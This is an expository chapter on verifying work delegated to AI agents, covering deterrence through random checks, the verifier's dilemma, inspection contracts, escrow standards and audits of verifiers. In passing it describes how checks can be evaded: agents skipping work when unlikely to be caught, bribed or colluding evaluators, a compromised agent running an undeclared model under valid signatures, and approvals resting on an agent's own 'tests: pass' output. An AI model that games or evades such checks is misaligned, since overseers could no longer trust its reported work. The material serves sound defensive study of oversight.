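Whoever decides how much to check may not be the one who bears the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who can do a task, delegate it to an AI system, or delegate it and check the result. In the paper's numerical example, the employee is right 75% of the time and the AI system 65%, and the employer loses twice as much as the employee from a failure. If the employee is bad at spotting errors and the task takes them 2 units of effort, delegating without checking raises their own payoff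 from 2.5 to 3.1 but lowers the employer's from 6.9 to 4.9.

In this model, the employee's payoff changes in proportion to the share of tasks delegated, so the employee nearly always does best by delegating everything or nothing. A slight difference in skill can therefore cause an abrupt change in behaviour. A more accurate AI system can leave the employer worse off, because some employees respond by delegating too much. The model has no false rejections, so it understates the downside of checking.

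### Checking often enough to deter

So far we have assumed a fixed share of bad results. But B may skip the work if it doesn't expect to be caught, and then the share depends on how often A checks.

Suppose that skipping the work saves the worker *g*. A checks a random share *p* of the results, each check catches skipped work with probability *d*, and a worker that A catches loses *L*. By skipping, the worker gains *g* and loses *pdL* on average, so skipping does not pay if

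$$p\,d\,L \ge g, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p \ge \frac{g}{d\,L}$$

Suppose B saves $2 by guessing which deliveries match the invoices, a check catches this half the time, and B loses $20 when caught. To deter B from guessing, A has to check at least 2/(0.5 × 20), or 20%, of the lists. With a penalty of $200, checking 2% would be enough. With a penalty of $4, A would have to check every list, and below $4 no amount of checking would deter B. As with random samples, A must wait until B has delivered the lists before choosing which ones to check.

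False rejections weaken the deterrent because an honest worker sometimes pays the penalty too. B now expects to lose *pdL* by skipping and *prL* by working honestly, so the condition becomes *p*(*d* − *r*)*L* ≥ *g*. With a false-reject rate of 10%, A has to check 25% of the lists instead of 20%, and an honest B pays an average of 50 cents per list in penalties, which it will presumably add to its price. Deterrence becomes very expensive when the verifier barely distinguishes good work from bad. With the error rates of TeamBench's weakest verifier, the penalty would have to be about $46 even if A checked everything.

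B could also fake only part of the job. *SEDULity* (2025), a design for a blockchain that rewards training AI models, therefore requires honest work to pay better than any mixture of honest and faked stages. In the invoice case, faking 10% of the lines would save B about 20 cents. If A redid ten random lines, it would find at least one fake 65% of the time, so cheating a little would be an even worse bet than skipping the whole job.

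The condition applies only to a worker that responds to incentives. If B misreads pallets as boxes, it saves nothing by the mistake, and a larger penalty will not prevent the error. The penalty also does not deter an attacker who has taken over B, because B's company pays it.

As with a legal claim, only B's company can bear the penalty, and it can respond by choosing a better model, changing B's instructions or withdrawing B from the market. So *g* should be what the company saves, for example by running a cheaper model, and *L* should include only what A can make the company lose. If the company can abandon B's name and register a new agent for a few cents, the threat of lost business deters it little. Withheld payment and a deposit are safer.

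### The verifier's dilemma

A might pay an outside checker instead of doing the checks itself. Suppose each check costs the checker 50 cents and it earns $10 for every bad result it finds. Even if it catches every one, checking is profitable only if more than 5% of the results are bad. If 1% are bad, the reward has to be more than $50, and as the share approaches zero, no fixed reward is enough. The checker is then better off reporting that everything is fine without looking.

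If the worker is certain to be honest, the checker can report "success" without looking and save the cost of checking. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) calls this the *verifier's dilemma* and proves that simple rewards and penalties cannot solve it. The theorem assumes that the checker reports only "success" or "fail", that honest work always passes, and that checking costs something. Under these assumptions, no payment scheme can make constant honesty and constant checking an equilibrium, meaning a state in which neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

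B instead mixes honesty and cheating. With the $10 reward and the earlier figures, a check finds skipped work half the time. B gains by skipping when the checker looks at fewer than 20% of the lists, and the checker gains by looking when B skips more than 10%. In the only equilibrium, the checker looks at 20% and B skips 10%. A larger penalty for B would not reduce the skipping, because the checker would look less often until skipping was tempting again. Zhao and colleagues report that opML, a system for running AI models on blockchains, also has an equilibrium in which workers cheat some of the time.

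The deterrence condition avoids this problem only if A can commit to its checking rate, because A may have an incentive to skip checks to save money once B behaves well. One solution is to have a program randomly choose which lists to check and withhold payment until the check is complete.

If an outside checker reviews the lists, A can plant errors in some of them. If 5% of the lists contain a planted error and the checker loses $20 for each one it misses, skipping the checks costs it an average of $1 per list, twice the cost of a check. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the checker will learn to look only for them.

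Planting errors requires someone whom everyone trusts to know the right answers. A can fill this role for itself, but a blockchain is supposed to work without such a party. Zhao and colleagues therefore combine planted errors with *peer prediction*, which pays each checker according to how its report compares with the others' reports. If the others are honest, a checker does best by checking the work and reporting what it finds, and it cannot expect a profit without checking. The proof assumes that the checkers' mistakes are independent given the true answer, which is doubtful for language models that share many errors.

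### Contracts with optional inspection

A cheap, rough check can help decide when to pay for a thorough one. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who buys text from a provider but cannot see which model wrote it, so the provider is tempted to use a cheap one. The user first sees a rough signal of quality, then follows a rule fixed in advance for whether to inspect the text and how much to pay. Payments cannot be negative, so at worst the provider earns nothing for its work.

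The researchers calculated the best such contract from data on answers to 805 prompts. The provider could choose between GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o. The rough signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the inspection was a human comparison with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. Under the best contract, the user inspects only short answers and pays $0.47 for those that win the comparison. The user pays $0.03 for long answers without inspecting them. Length is a useful signal here because GPT-4o Mini, the cheapest model, tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o.

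This contract makes GPT-4o the provider's most profitable choice. If a winning answer is worth $2 to the user, the user gains $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best contract without optional inspection. But the provider in this study could choose only which model to use. A real provider could also tell the cheap model to write short answers, so a delegator would have to recalculate the contract when workers adapt to it.

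In a second calculation, based on success rates on SWE-bench, the user ran two tests on a coding agent's work and could then pay for eight more. When tests were cheap, the user did best to run the extra tests after two passes. At higher prices, it was best to run them only after two failures, probably because a good model seldom fails both tests. When tests were more expensive still, it was best to skip the extra tests entirely. When the number of tests at each stage could vary, three at first and 17 later worked best.

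The cost of inspection can also cancel out everything the user would gain from better work. Saig and colleagues give an example in which good work is worth $2 to the user and costs the provider $1, while bad work costs nothing and is worthless. If the user needs a $1 inspection to tell good work from bad, it pays $1 for the inspection and $1 for the work, and gains nothing from delegating.

With random inspections, the user can halve the inspection rate and double the payment that depends on the inspection, which saves money and leaves the provider's incentive unchanged. Since the user can always repeat this step, there is no best contract, and repeating it makes the payments enormous and extremely rare. The deterrence condition likewise allows fewer checks when the penalty is larger. With a penalty of $20,000, A would need to check only one list in 5,000. But few small companies could pay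 such a penalty, and a single false accusation could ruin an honest one.

Saig and colleagues show that a best contract exists again under either of two realistic restrictions: inspections can only reduce the payment, or the user cannot commit to an inspection rate. Under the second restriction, a contract can rely on random inspections only if the user would have no reason to skip them when the time comes. Random inspection can still save money under either restriction.

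*Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) analyses a different task, in which the worker recommends one of several options and may lie about its value. Suppose the retailer has 100 offers for warehouse space, exactly one of which would save it $1,000, and examining each offer costs $20. If A searched alone, it would examine about 50 offers on average and spend the whole saving. If B already knows the offers, A can ask for one recommendation and examine only that offer. B may favour an offer that pays it a commission, so A announces in advance that it will reject any offer below a certain value.

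Neither method is good enough alone. Searching without B can cost far too much, as in this example. Always inspecting the option B recommends fails when inspection is very expensive, since A might do better to choose an option unseen. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that if B's advice is free, the better of the two methods gives A at least a third of what the best possible scheme would, whatever B's preferences. The guarantee rises to half if every option costs the same to inspect.

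The proof shows that the best possible result is at most the sum of two amounts. The first is the average value of the best option A could choose unseen, which A can always get without B. The second is the expected value of the best option after subtracting its inspection cost, and B's recommendation secures at least half of this. This is a worst-case guarantee, so A may do much better in practice.

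### Accepting by default, with deposits

Many blockchain systems check a result only if somebody objects. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep, so that no single company can alter it, and programs on it can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. In a forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for AI agents, the developers of a system called AgentChain describe how theirs works:

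1. The client deposits the payment, and the worker deposits money of its own.
2. The worker returns the result with a hash that commits it to the state of its computation.
3. For a limited time, anyone watching can dispute the result.
4. If somebody does, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step, and a proof of that step decides who is right. The loser forfeits its deposit to the winner.

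If nobody objects during the dispute period, the result stands. This saves checking when most work is good, but it reverses the rule that a missing verdict counts as a refusal. A bad result becomes final if everyone who might object is asleep, offline or unwilling to pay for a check. Outside watchers face the verifier's dilemma because they earn nothing while the workers are honest. A is a more reliable watcher because it bears the loss from a bad result. The dispute period has to be longer than A's check takes, and A must not make irreversible payments based on the result until the period is over.

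Other systems settle disputes by vote. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a group of randomly chosen verifiers judges a language model's output, and a second group can review a disputed verdict. If 80% of verifiers are honest and each honest one errs 5% of the time, the paper's formula gives a second group of 35 at least a 99% chance of reaching the right verdict.

The scheme pays verifiers 6 units for agreeing with the winning side and charges them 2 for disagreeing. A verifier that always approved would therefore profit if it matched the winning side more than a quarter of the time. The payments alone do not solve the verifier's dilemma, so the system must also require verifiers to show that they did the computation.

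The 99% figure also assumes independent mistakes. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, a review of systems for trade between agents, give a formula for the effective number of verifiers when every pair's errors have correlation *ρ*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.2, 35 verifiers are worth about 4.5 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than five.

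### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Step 4 of AgentChain's procedure uses *refereed delegation*, in which two workers do the same computation and a judge with little computing power decides between them if they disagree. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea to Feige and colleagues and notes that such protocols are simpler and much more efficient than those for a single untrusted worker, but they assume that at least one worker is honest.

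Suppose the computation has 1,024 steps. Each worker records a hash of the computer's state after every step. The workers agree on the starting state but not on the final one, so the judge asks both for the hash after step 512. If the hashes match, the first disagreement comes later; otherwise it is in the first half. After ten such questions, the judge has found one step where the workers agree on the state before it but not on the state after it. The judge runs that step and sees which worker is wrong. AgentChain divides the computation into eight parts each time instead of two, so 11 rounds are enough for four billion steps.

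When the task is training an AI model, even one step may be too large for the judge to run. *Verde* (2025) therefore searches within the step for the first operation on which the workers disagree, such as a matrix multiplication. The workers also supply hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs, so the judge can settle the dispute without running the other operations. This reduces both the judge's computation and the data it receives by a factor of about 100.

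If both workers return the same wrong answer, because they collude or share a bug, there is no dispute, so the judge never checks the answer. A also pays twice, unless the second worker starts only when somebody objects.

The method also needs exactly repeatable computation, because the judge would blame an honest worker for a rounding difference. Both workers must use the same program, inputs and random numbers. They must also either do their additions in the same order or run a whole-number version of the model, like Solberg's.

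B's matching program could meet these requirements, but the report on transport costs has no fixed sequence of steps for the judge to search. *Refereed Learning* mentions a related approach in which AI agents debate each other to help a weaker judge. Debate may narrow the dispute over the report to a single question, such as whether fuel prices or longer routes raised the costs, but the judge may still be unable to tell which side is right.

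### ERC-8183: payment on one evaluator's word

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for paying agents on the Ethereum blockchain. The client creates a job, names a single evaluator and a deadline, and places the payment in *escrow*, where a program holds it until the job ends. The worker then submits a reference to its result, such as a hash. After that, only the evaluator can mark the job complete or reject it.

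| What the evaluator does | Who gets the money | Who loses if this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the work | Worker | Client, who has paid for bad work |
| Rejects the work | Client | Worker, who gets nothing for good work |
| Nothing before the deadline | Client, once somebody claims the refund | Worker, if the work was good |

Once the money is in escrow, the client cannot withdraw it on its own, which protects a worker that has already started. But the standard has no procedure for disputes, and Crapis and colleagues state that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject anything. The evaluator may be a program that checks a proof, or the client itself. A client acting as evaluator could keep good work and let the deadline pass.

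Sun and colleagues tested the escrow program unchanged on a local blockchain. Each task was simply to compute the hash of a document, so a program could check the worker's answer exactly.

| Type of evaluator | Bad work paid for | Good work paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever holds the evaluator's key decides freely | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program checks the hash, but only the evaluator can start it | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
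| The worker can start the same program | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

These results show what the rules permit, not how often errors occur, because the researchers chose the evaluator's behaviour in each case. An exact check protects the client from paying for bad work, but it protects the worker only if the worker can start the check itself before the deadline. After the deadline, the evaluator can still approve the work if nobody has claimed the refund, so the money goes to whichever side acts first.

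How software reads a verdict also affects who gets paid. In another test, Sun and colleagues passed language models' judgements of 120 answers through the escrow program. With a strict parser, 232 of 1,920 payments expired without a usable verdict, and the client got the money back. A more tolerant parser recovered 91 of these verdicts despite their formatting errors, and 67 of them led to payments. Of those 67 payments, 40 were for answers that human raters had scored below the required standard, so the client would have been better off with the refund.

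ERC-8183 does not require the evaluator to risk any money. Sun and colleagues calculate how large a deposit would have to be to deter bribery. If a false approval is worth *g* to the attacker, the job needs *t* approvals, and an evaluator that votes falsely loses its deposit *b* with probability *q*, then bribery does not pay if

$$b > \frac{g}{t\,q}$$

The same deterrence condition applies to the evaluator. For a gain of $100, one required approval and a 50% chance of losing the deposit, the deposit has to exceed $200. With two required approvals, each evaluator has to deposit more than $100. For work that calls for judgement, such as the transport report, *q* may be close to zero, because nobody can prove that an approval was dishonest. Deposits also don't stop an attacker from tricking honest evaluators into a mistake. If only false approvals lead to a penalty, evaluators may reject good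 work to be safe.

### ERC-8004: a public record of checks

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) would make the results of such checks public. It proposes three registries on a blockchain: one for agents' identities, one for feedback from their clients, and one for validation results. In the version published by Ethereum, the worker's owner or operator requests a validation and names the validator. The request links to the task's inputs and outputs and normally includes their hash. Only the named validator can respond. It gives a score from 0 to 100, which it can change later, and may include a link to its evidence.

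The registry could prove to A that a certain validator gave B's list a score of 80, but it couldn't show how the validator checked the list or whether B's company had picked a lenient validator. The standard leaves rewards and penalties for validators to other systems.

The validation registry was not yet in real use in mid-2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, published in June, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed deployment of it on the main networks of Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain or Base up to 13 May. Quicknode's list for programmers, *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), last updated on 26 April, shows the registry only on test networks while a working group completes the procedure for reports from protected hardware. When 0G Labs (2026) announced in July that ERC-8004 was available on its network, it had deployed only the identity and feedback registries, and the standard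 was still a draft.

The feedback registry is in use, but the feedback in it is poor. Xiong and colleagues classified 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as part of coordinated groups of fake reviewers. Without those reviewers' feedback, 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of the rated agents, respectively, would have no valid feedback. The feedback is also not usually tied to actual jobs. Sun and colleagues examined 219 feedback documents from Ethereum and found none with a task identifier.

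The median cost of creating or destroying a reputation was about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two networks. A worker that can replace a lost reputation for a few cents has little incentive to protect it. If A uses the deterrence condition to set its checking rate, it should count a bad rating in this registry as almost no penalty.

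## Who controls the verifier and what it must trust

In ERC-8004, the worker's side chooses who validates its work, which is an obvious weakness. But anyone who runs a verifier has their own interests and blind spots. In the invoice case, the operator could be B's company, the retailer, an outside firm, or the platform that carries messages between A and B.

### Four places to put it

B's company has the most information, including B's logs and prompts and the messages from C, so it is best placed to find a mistake. But it also wants to be paid, and it can change the verifier, skip it, or rerun it until the list passes. B's own checks are useful to A because they reduce the number of bad lists that arrive, but A should treat their verdict only as a claim by B.

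At the retailer, B cannot change the verifier. Only the retailer or someone who breaks into its systems can. The verifier uses what B sends and the retailer's own records. It serves the retailer, so B risks unfair rejections.

An outside firm receives what the two sides choose to give it. Its own staff can falsify the verdict, and its loyalty depends on who hires it. Good evidence of this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other agencies recheck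 a random selection of their reports. In the second year, these auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. They reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their emissions. According to Harvard Business School's summary of the study for managers, audits were 80% more likely to be falsely favorable when the factory selected and paid the auditor. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most.

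*SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists four further risks of using an AI evaluator. A worker can bribe the evaluator, or one company can secretly run both. An attacker can also flood the candidate pool with its own evaluators, or insert a malicious one when the evaluator is assigned.

A platform can apply the same check to every delivery and withhold payment until the result passes. It has only the data sent through it, so it could detect a missing invoice number but not a wrong comparison, unless the retailer uploads its delivery records. Its operator can alter any verdict, and probably earns more from completed jobs than from refused ones. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined a marketplace where AI agents hire people and found no sign of moderation in its early period. Requests to create 100 accounts with shared passwords stayed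 up for their full term, and several problematic jobs carried the platform's "certified" badge. Seven simple screening rules would have caught the worst cases.

Wherever the verifier runs, its verdict must control what happens next. Sun and colleagues examined 12 systems and standards for trade between agents. None fully limited the acceptance of bad work or fully guaranteed that good work had a way to be accepted. Several of the 12 only authorise payments and were not designed to judge work, so the danger is assuming that some other component judges it.

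### What the receiving side gains

If A controls the verifier, B cannot edit the tests, pick a lenient judge or learn the random sample in advance. The list also goes unused if the verifier returns no verdict. The retailer has a reason to check properly because it bears the loss from a bad list.

But A can control the verification and still be unable to judge the transport report. The report may rely on a freight-price database that A cannot open, contain a statistical argument that A's model is too weak to follow, or depend on records that exist only in C's systems. A then needs help to verify it.

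Suzuki and Abe (2026), in *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems*, analyse the same problem for credentials such as diplomas and argue that a verifier can hand over any computation but must choose its own assumptions, because whoever chooses them is really making the decision. If an outside firm sends A evidence that A can recheck, such as the number of the relevant delivery record, A doesn't have to trust the firm's judgement. If the firm sends only "accept", A has to assume that the firm did the work correctly. Each such hand-off saves effort but adds a party to trust. If thousands of delegators use the same firm, a single break-in at the firm could corrupt all their verdicts.

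A could check the transport report's arithmetic itself, pay a freight specialist to check the prices, and then decide whether those checks are enough.

### What each method takes on trust

Every method in the table has a component whose failure produces a wrong verdict while the check appears to work normally.

| Method | Trusted component | What a false verdict looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | A's program and input data | A's program has the same bug as B's, so two wrong totals agree |
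| Tests | The test cases and the machine that runs them | B's program passes because it works on the tested inputs and fails on others |
| Judging model | The model's judgement and its resistance to manipulation | A well-written report with an invented cause passes |
| Signed records | The signing service, its key and whatever reports events to it | The log contains a valid entry for a test that never ran |
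| Protected hardware | The processor, the manufacturer's keys and the approved program | A valid report names the approved program, but another one did the work |
| Mandates | The principal's key and the software that showed the principal what to sign | A refund that nobody wanted carries the retailer's valid signature |
| Deposits | Somebody who will object, and whoever settles the dispute | A bad list becomes final because nobody objected, or an honest worker loses its deposit |

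A shared bug is easier to discover than a stolen key. Anyone with the invoices and a different program can expose the bug, but that check would not reveal the theft. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), a paper on controlling agents' use of tools, describes a compromised agent that holds a valid certificate but runs a different model from the one it declared. The agent signs the output, and every check of the certificate and signature passes.

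Two methods, like two signers, protect better than one only if they are independent. For example, a signed log and a signed mandate are not independent if one server holds both keys.

Suzuki and Abe recommend writing down each assumption with its scope, its date and the party responsible for it. This is tedious but useful. If researchers announce an attack on a type of processor in July, A can recheck only the results that relied on that processor, provided it recorded which ones did. Otherwise it has to recheck everything or accept that some results may be wrong.

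### Verify-gated completion

A company that runs both the worker and the verifier can still separate their powers. In *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, Nguyen and Tran (2026) describe a system in which a worker can propose that its task is complete but cannot declare it complete. The worker submits a claim and a packet of evidence, which must also list what is missing. A separate verifier admits the claim only if eleven conditions hold, including that the evidence is sufficient, the information behind it is current, and no objection is open. If a condition fails, the system withholds the claim. If the task is still recoverable, the system also names somebody to fix the problem, and the repaired work must go through the same check.

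The verifier, like the Verifier in TeamBench, can read the work but not change it. It therefore cannot repair the work itself and have that unchecked repair logged as a successful check.

Nguyen and Tran counted 1,800 verification events with a known outcome, and the verifier admitted the claim in 1,791 of them, or 99.5%. This figure doesn't show how often the verifier was right, since a verifier that approved every claim would reach 100%. Nobody independently established which claims should have been admitted, so the study provides neither a false-accept rate nor a false-reject rate.

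Almost all the events were also artificial. Only 17 came from production, and in those the verifier admitted nine claims and blocked eight, with no specific reason recorded for the blocks. A single burst of reporting accounted for 1,762 of the 1,801 events in the data. The researchers did not run the system without the gate for comparison, and they acknowledge that they cannot say whether the gate improves results. Their evidence supports the more modest claim that such a gate can leave a record somebody can inspect afterwards.

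They also tested a second, automatic checker, which flagged 518 of 2,044 cases as risky. Only two of the 518 were real blocks, so it was sensible to let this checker give advice but not block anything. One operator ran the whole system, and a dishonest operator could replace the verifier, so the design mainly protects against careless workers.

### When the delegator is the problem

A verifier that A controls does not protect B from the retailer, which could reject a perfect list, keep it, and refuse to pay. Tomašev and colleagues also warn of *reputation sabotage*, in which a delegator gives a competitor's agent genuine tasks and falsely reports that the agent failed.

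Delegators may also underpay because they judge badly. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes a market in which 25 agents, built on five models, traded tasks such as data analysis and document editing. The delegating agent inspected each result without knowing its benchmark score, then paid between half and all of the agreed price. Delegators recognised excellent work and obvious failures, but for results that scored above 0 and below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, payment correlated only weakly with quality (0.16). They also paid less than 95% of the agreed price for 14% of adequate results (those that scored at least 0.5).

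These figures don't separate misjudgement from greed, since the delegator kept the difference in either case. Telling agents to be honest or collaborative did not reliably help. Agents with a record of paying in full tended to end up richer, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the market gradually pushes bad payers out. Another possible explanation is that richer agents can afford to pay more.

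Guaranteeing the worker half the price limits what a dishonest delegator can gain, but the worker also receives that half for worthless work. If an exact check exists, it is better to let the worker start it, which solved the problem in the tests of ERC-8183. For other work, Tomašev and colleagues want contracts to protect the worker as rigorously as the delegator, with compensation for cancelled tasks. A delegator that disputes a result would have to put up a deposit matching the worker's, and a panel would settle the dispute if no program could.

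Whether this deters false objections depends on the panel. Suppose the price and both deposits are $40, and the loser's deposit goes to the winner. By objecting to good work, A gains $80 if the panel gets it wrong and loses $40 if the panel gets it right. If the panel is right with probability *q*, A's expected gain is

$$80(1-q) - 40q = 80 - 120q$$

so cheating pays unless the panel recognises good work more than two thirds of the time. If the forfeited deposit goes to neither side, A stands to gain only $40, and anything above one half is enough. Neither version would stop a delegator that is willing to lose $40 to damage a rival.

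Escrow doesn't help if the delegator gets what it wants before the job formally starts. On the marketplace where AI agents hire people, one requester made applicants follow it on social media in order to apply, so it gained followers without accepting or paying anyone. Of 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 showed no filled places, which suggests that this practice was common. An agent could do the same with free trials. If A asked ten workers to check a different 200 invoices each as a trial, it would get all 2,000 checked without paying.

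One remedy is to exchange the result and the payment in a single step. Sun and colleagues describe A402, a research prototype that does this with protected hardware. The worker no longer has to deliver the result before it is paid, but A still needs a way to judge the result before the exchange goes through.

### Evidence that the worker cannot show

B may refuse to hand over evidence for honest reasons, but A cannot tell such a refusal from an attempt to hide bad work. B's matching rules may be a trade secret, and the transport report may draw on prices that B's other customers paid. Privacy laws, such as the GDPR in Europe or HIPAA for health data in the United States, may forbid disclosure. B must also consider that A's questions could be an attempt to copy it. Tomašev and colleagues describe delegators that use seemingly ordinary tasks to extract a worker's hidden instructions or its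 ways of reasoning.

There are several ways to check without full disclosure, and each has a price:

- An outside auditor examines the evidence and tells A only the verdict. A has to trust the auditor's judgement, and B has to trust its discretion.
- B gives a zero-knowledge proof that a result follows from data it has committed to. A still has to trust that the freight prices in the data are real.
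- The two sides agree on a checking function, and B runs it on encrypted data so that only A can decrypt the answer. If A may choose a new function each time, it can ask about one customer after another until it has learned most of the data.

Suzuki and Abe point out that when a verifier looks up a credential's status online, the lookup reveals to the status service who is checking whom and when. If A looked up B's certificate after every delivery, the service's operator could work out how much business the two companies do. B can avoid this by attaching a recent signed status to each result, but A then has to accept a status that may be a few hours old.

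If B cannot accept any of these arrangements, the verdict should be "unresolved". A can still use the transport report to decide which contracts to examine more closely, but it shouldn't cancel any of them on that basis.

### Who checks the verifier

Reading a verifier's code does not show how reliable it is. *Veritas* (2026), a system that generates verifiers for agents' tasks, relies on test results whose correctness is known in advance. Its method includes these requirements:

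- The verifier accepts a reference solution.
- The test set contains results it accepts and results it rejects, which would expose a verifier that always gives the same answer.
- If somebody deletes one of the verifier's checks, at least one test result reveals the deletion.
- Three runs give the same verdicts.

The deletion test is particularly useful for finding rules that none of the planted lists test. If A removes the rule against duplicate invoice numbers from its verifier and every planted list still gets the same verdict, A doesn't know whether that rule ever worked.

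Planted cases should include unusual good results as well as bad ones. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes an audit that used 400 correct outputs in a different form and 800 corrupted outputs, drawn from 100 tasks. The researchers used other tasks to set the corruption method and the verifier's thresholds beforehand, and people reviewed 200 of the 1,200 cases. If a verifier accepted none of 800 independent bad results, its true false-accept rate would probably be below 0.4%. But eight corruptions of the same task are hardly independent, so the uncertainty is greater. *Veritas* also acknowledges that such tests cover only the results somebody thought to build.

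A second, independently built verifier helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Of the 120 answers in Sun and colleagues' escrow test, human raters had scored 72 below the required standard, and the language model Qwen3.5 9B approved 19 of those. When the researchers also required approval from Gemma 4 E4B, a model from another company, 17 of the 19 still passed. Gemma rejected none of the 19, and the other two failed only because it gave no usable verdict on them.

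The third option is to audit later, which requires the original material. Sun and colleagues point out that an auditor can't tell good work from bad if the record holds only a reference to the result and an approval. A therefore has to keep the result itself and the evidence, or at least a hash that ties the approval to a copy kept elsewhere.

Suppose A receives 1,000 lists a month, 100 of them bad, and its verifier accepts 5% of bad lists and rejects 10% of good ones. A then uses 815 lists, five of which are bad. If a clerk rechecks 50 of the 815 at random, the sample has about a 27% chance of containing a bad one. If a software update then causes the verifier to accept 50% of bad lists, A uses 860 lists, 50 of them bad, and the chance rises to about 95%. The clerk's recheck catches few of the bad lists but will probably reveal within a month that the verifier has broken.

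A second clerk could audit the first, and a third could audit the second. But while the verifier works normally, the first clerk's sample contains a bad list only about once every three months. A second clerk would cost as much as the first and hardly ever find anything, so it is cheaper to test the first clerk occasionally with a known bad list. In practice, the chain of checks ends where another layer would cost more than it saves. For the currency conversions, it can end with a calculation that anyone can repeat. For most other work, it ends with a person at the retailer deciding that the evidence is good enough, a decision that Suzuki and Abe say nobody can delegate.

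### The responsibility vacuum

That person may not have time to check. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that approval becomes a formality once decisions arrive faster than people can check them. They distinguish *authority*, the formal right to approve a decision, from *capacity*, the ability to work out in the time available what the decision does and how it could go wrong. A *responsibility vacuum* exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both authority and capacity.

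Let *G* be the number of decisions that need approval each day and *H* the number that a person can properly verify. As long as *G* ≤ *H*, the approver can understand each one. Romanchuk and Bondar claim that above some threshold, *G* > *τH*, checking stops working altogether rather than just getting worse, and the approver signs because the automated checks have passed. In their view, adding automated checks makes the problem worse, because a busy approver turns to whatever is quickest to read. After an accident, the approver points to the checks, which turn out to rest on the agent's own report. In one of their code examples, a program treats work as tested if the agent's output contains the words "tests: pass".

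The paper offers no measurements. Romanchuk and Bondar say that the conclusion follows from their assumptions and needs no empirical test, so their argument depends on whether those assumptions are true.

Agents can produce more decisions than any fixed staff can read. If a clerk can check 20 lists a day and the agents deliver 400, training won't enable the clerk to check them all.

The argument also assumes that a person must approve every decision individually and that nobody is responsible for batches. Organisations choose this arrangement and can change it. The clerk could check a random 20 of the 400 lists and sign only for those. With the earlier figures, where B saves $2 by guessing and a check catches it half the time, checking 5% of the lists is enough to deter B if B loses at least $80 when caught. So some useful checking remains possible well above the supposed threshold, though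 nobody has understood all 400 lists.

The sharp threshold is an assertion about how people behave. Reviewers under pressure might instead get worse gradually, or read the large invoices carefully and approve the rest with little scrutiny. Reviewers may also approve work as a formality even when they aren't overloaded, since the human verifiers in TeamBench approved all 11 submissions they received.

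The claim that automated checks add no capacity is partly a matter of definition, because Romanchuk and Bondar count only a person's own understanding as verification. This is too strict for currency conversion, where a program that recomputes every amount is more reliable than a tired clerk, and the clerk doesn't need to check the results. But their worry is justified for the transport report, because a manager with ten minutes may well take passed checks on the arithmetic as approval of the whole report.

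AI can also help build more verifiers. When Rosset and colleagues had an AI agent develop a verifier for computer-use tasks, the agent reached 70% of the expert-built verifier's quality in 5% of the time. Checking capacity can therefore grow faster than Romanchuk and Bondar allow. However, the agent had trouble finding the most important design decisions, which people still had to supply, and building verifiers faster doesn't settle who is responsible for their mistakes.

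They say an organisation can respond by limiting the number of decisions, making somebody responsible for whole batches or for the system, or letting the system decide and accepting liability as an organisation. For the retailer, the second option seems the most practical. One manager would answer for the sampling rate, the spending limits and the verifier's measured error rates, which one person has time to understand. That manager also needs the power to stop the agents and enough information to know when to use it. Zhu and Cai rightly warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

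The argument applies only to decisions that are irreversible or expensive to get wrong. If the retailer holds each payment for a day, it can still cancel one that was approved by mistake, and the clerk can use the day to check the largest payments.
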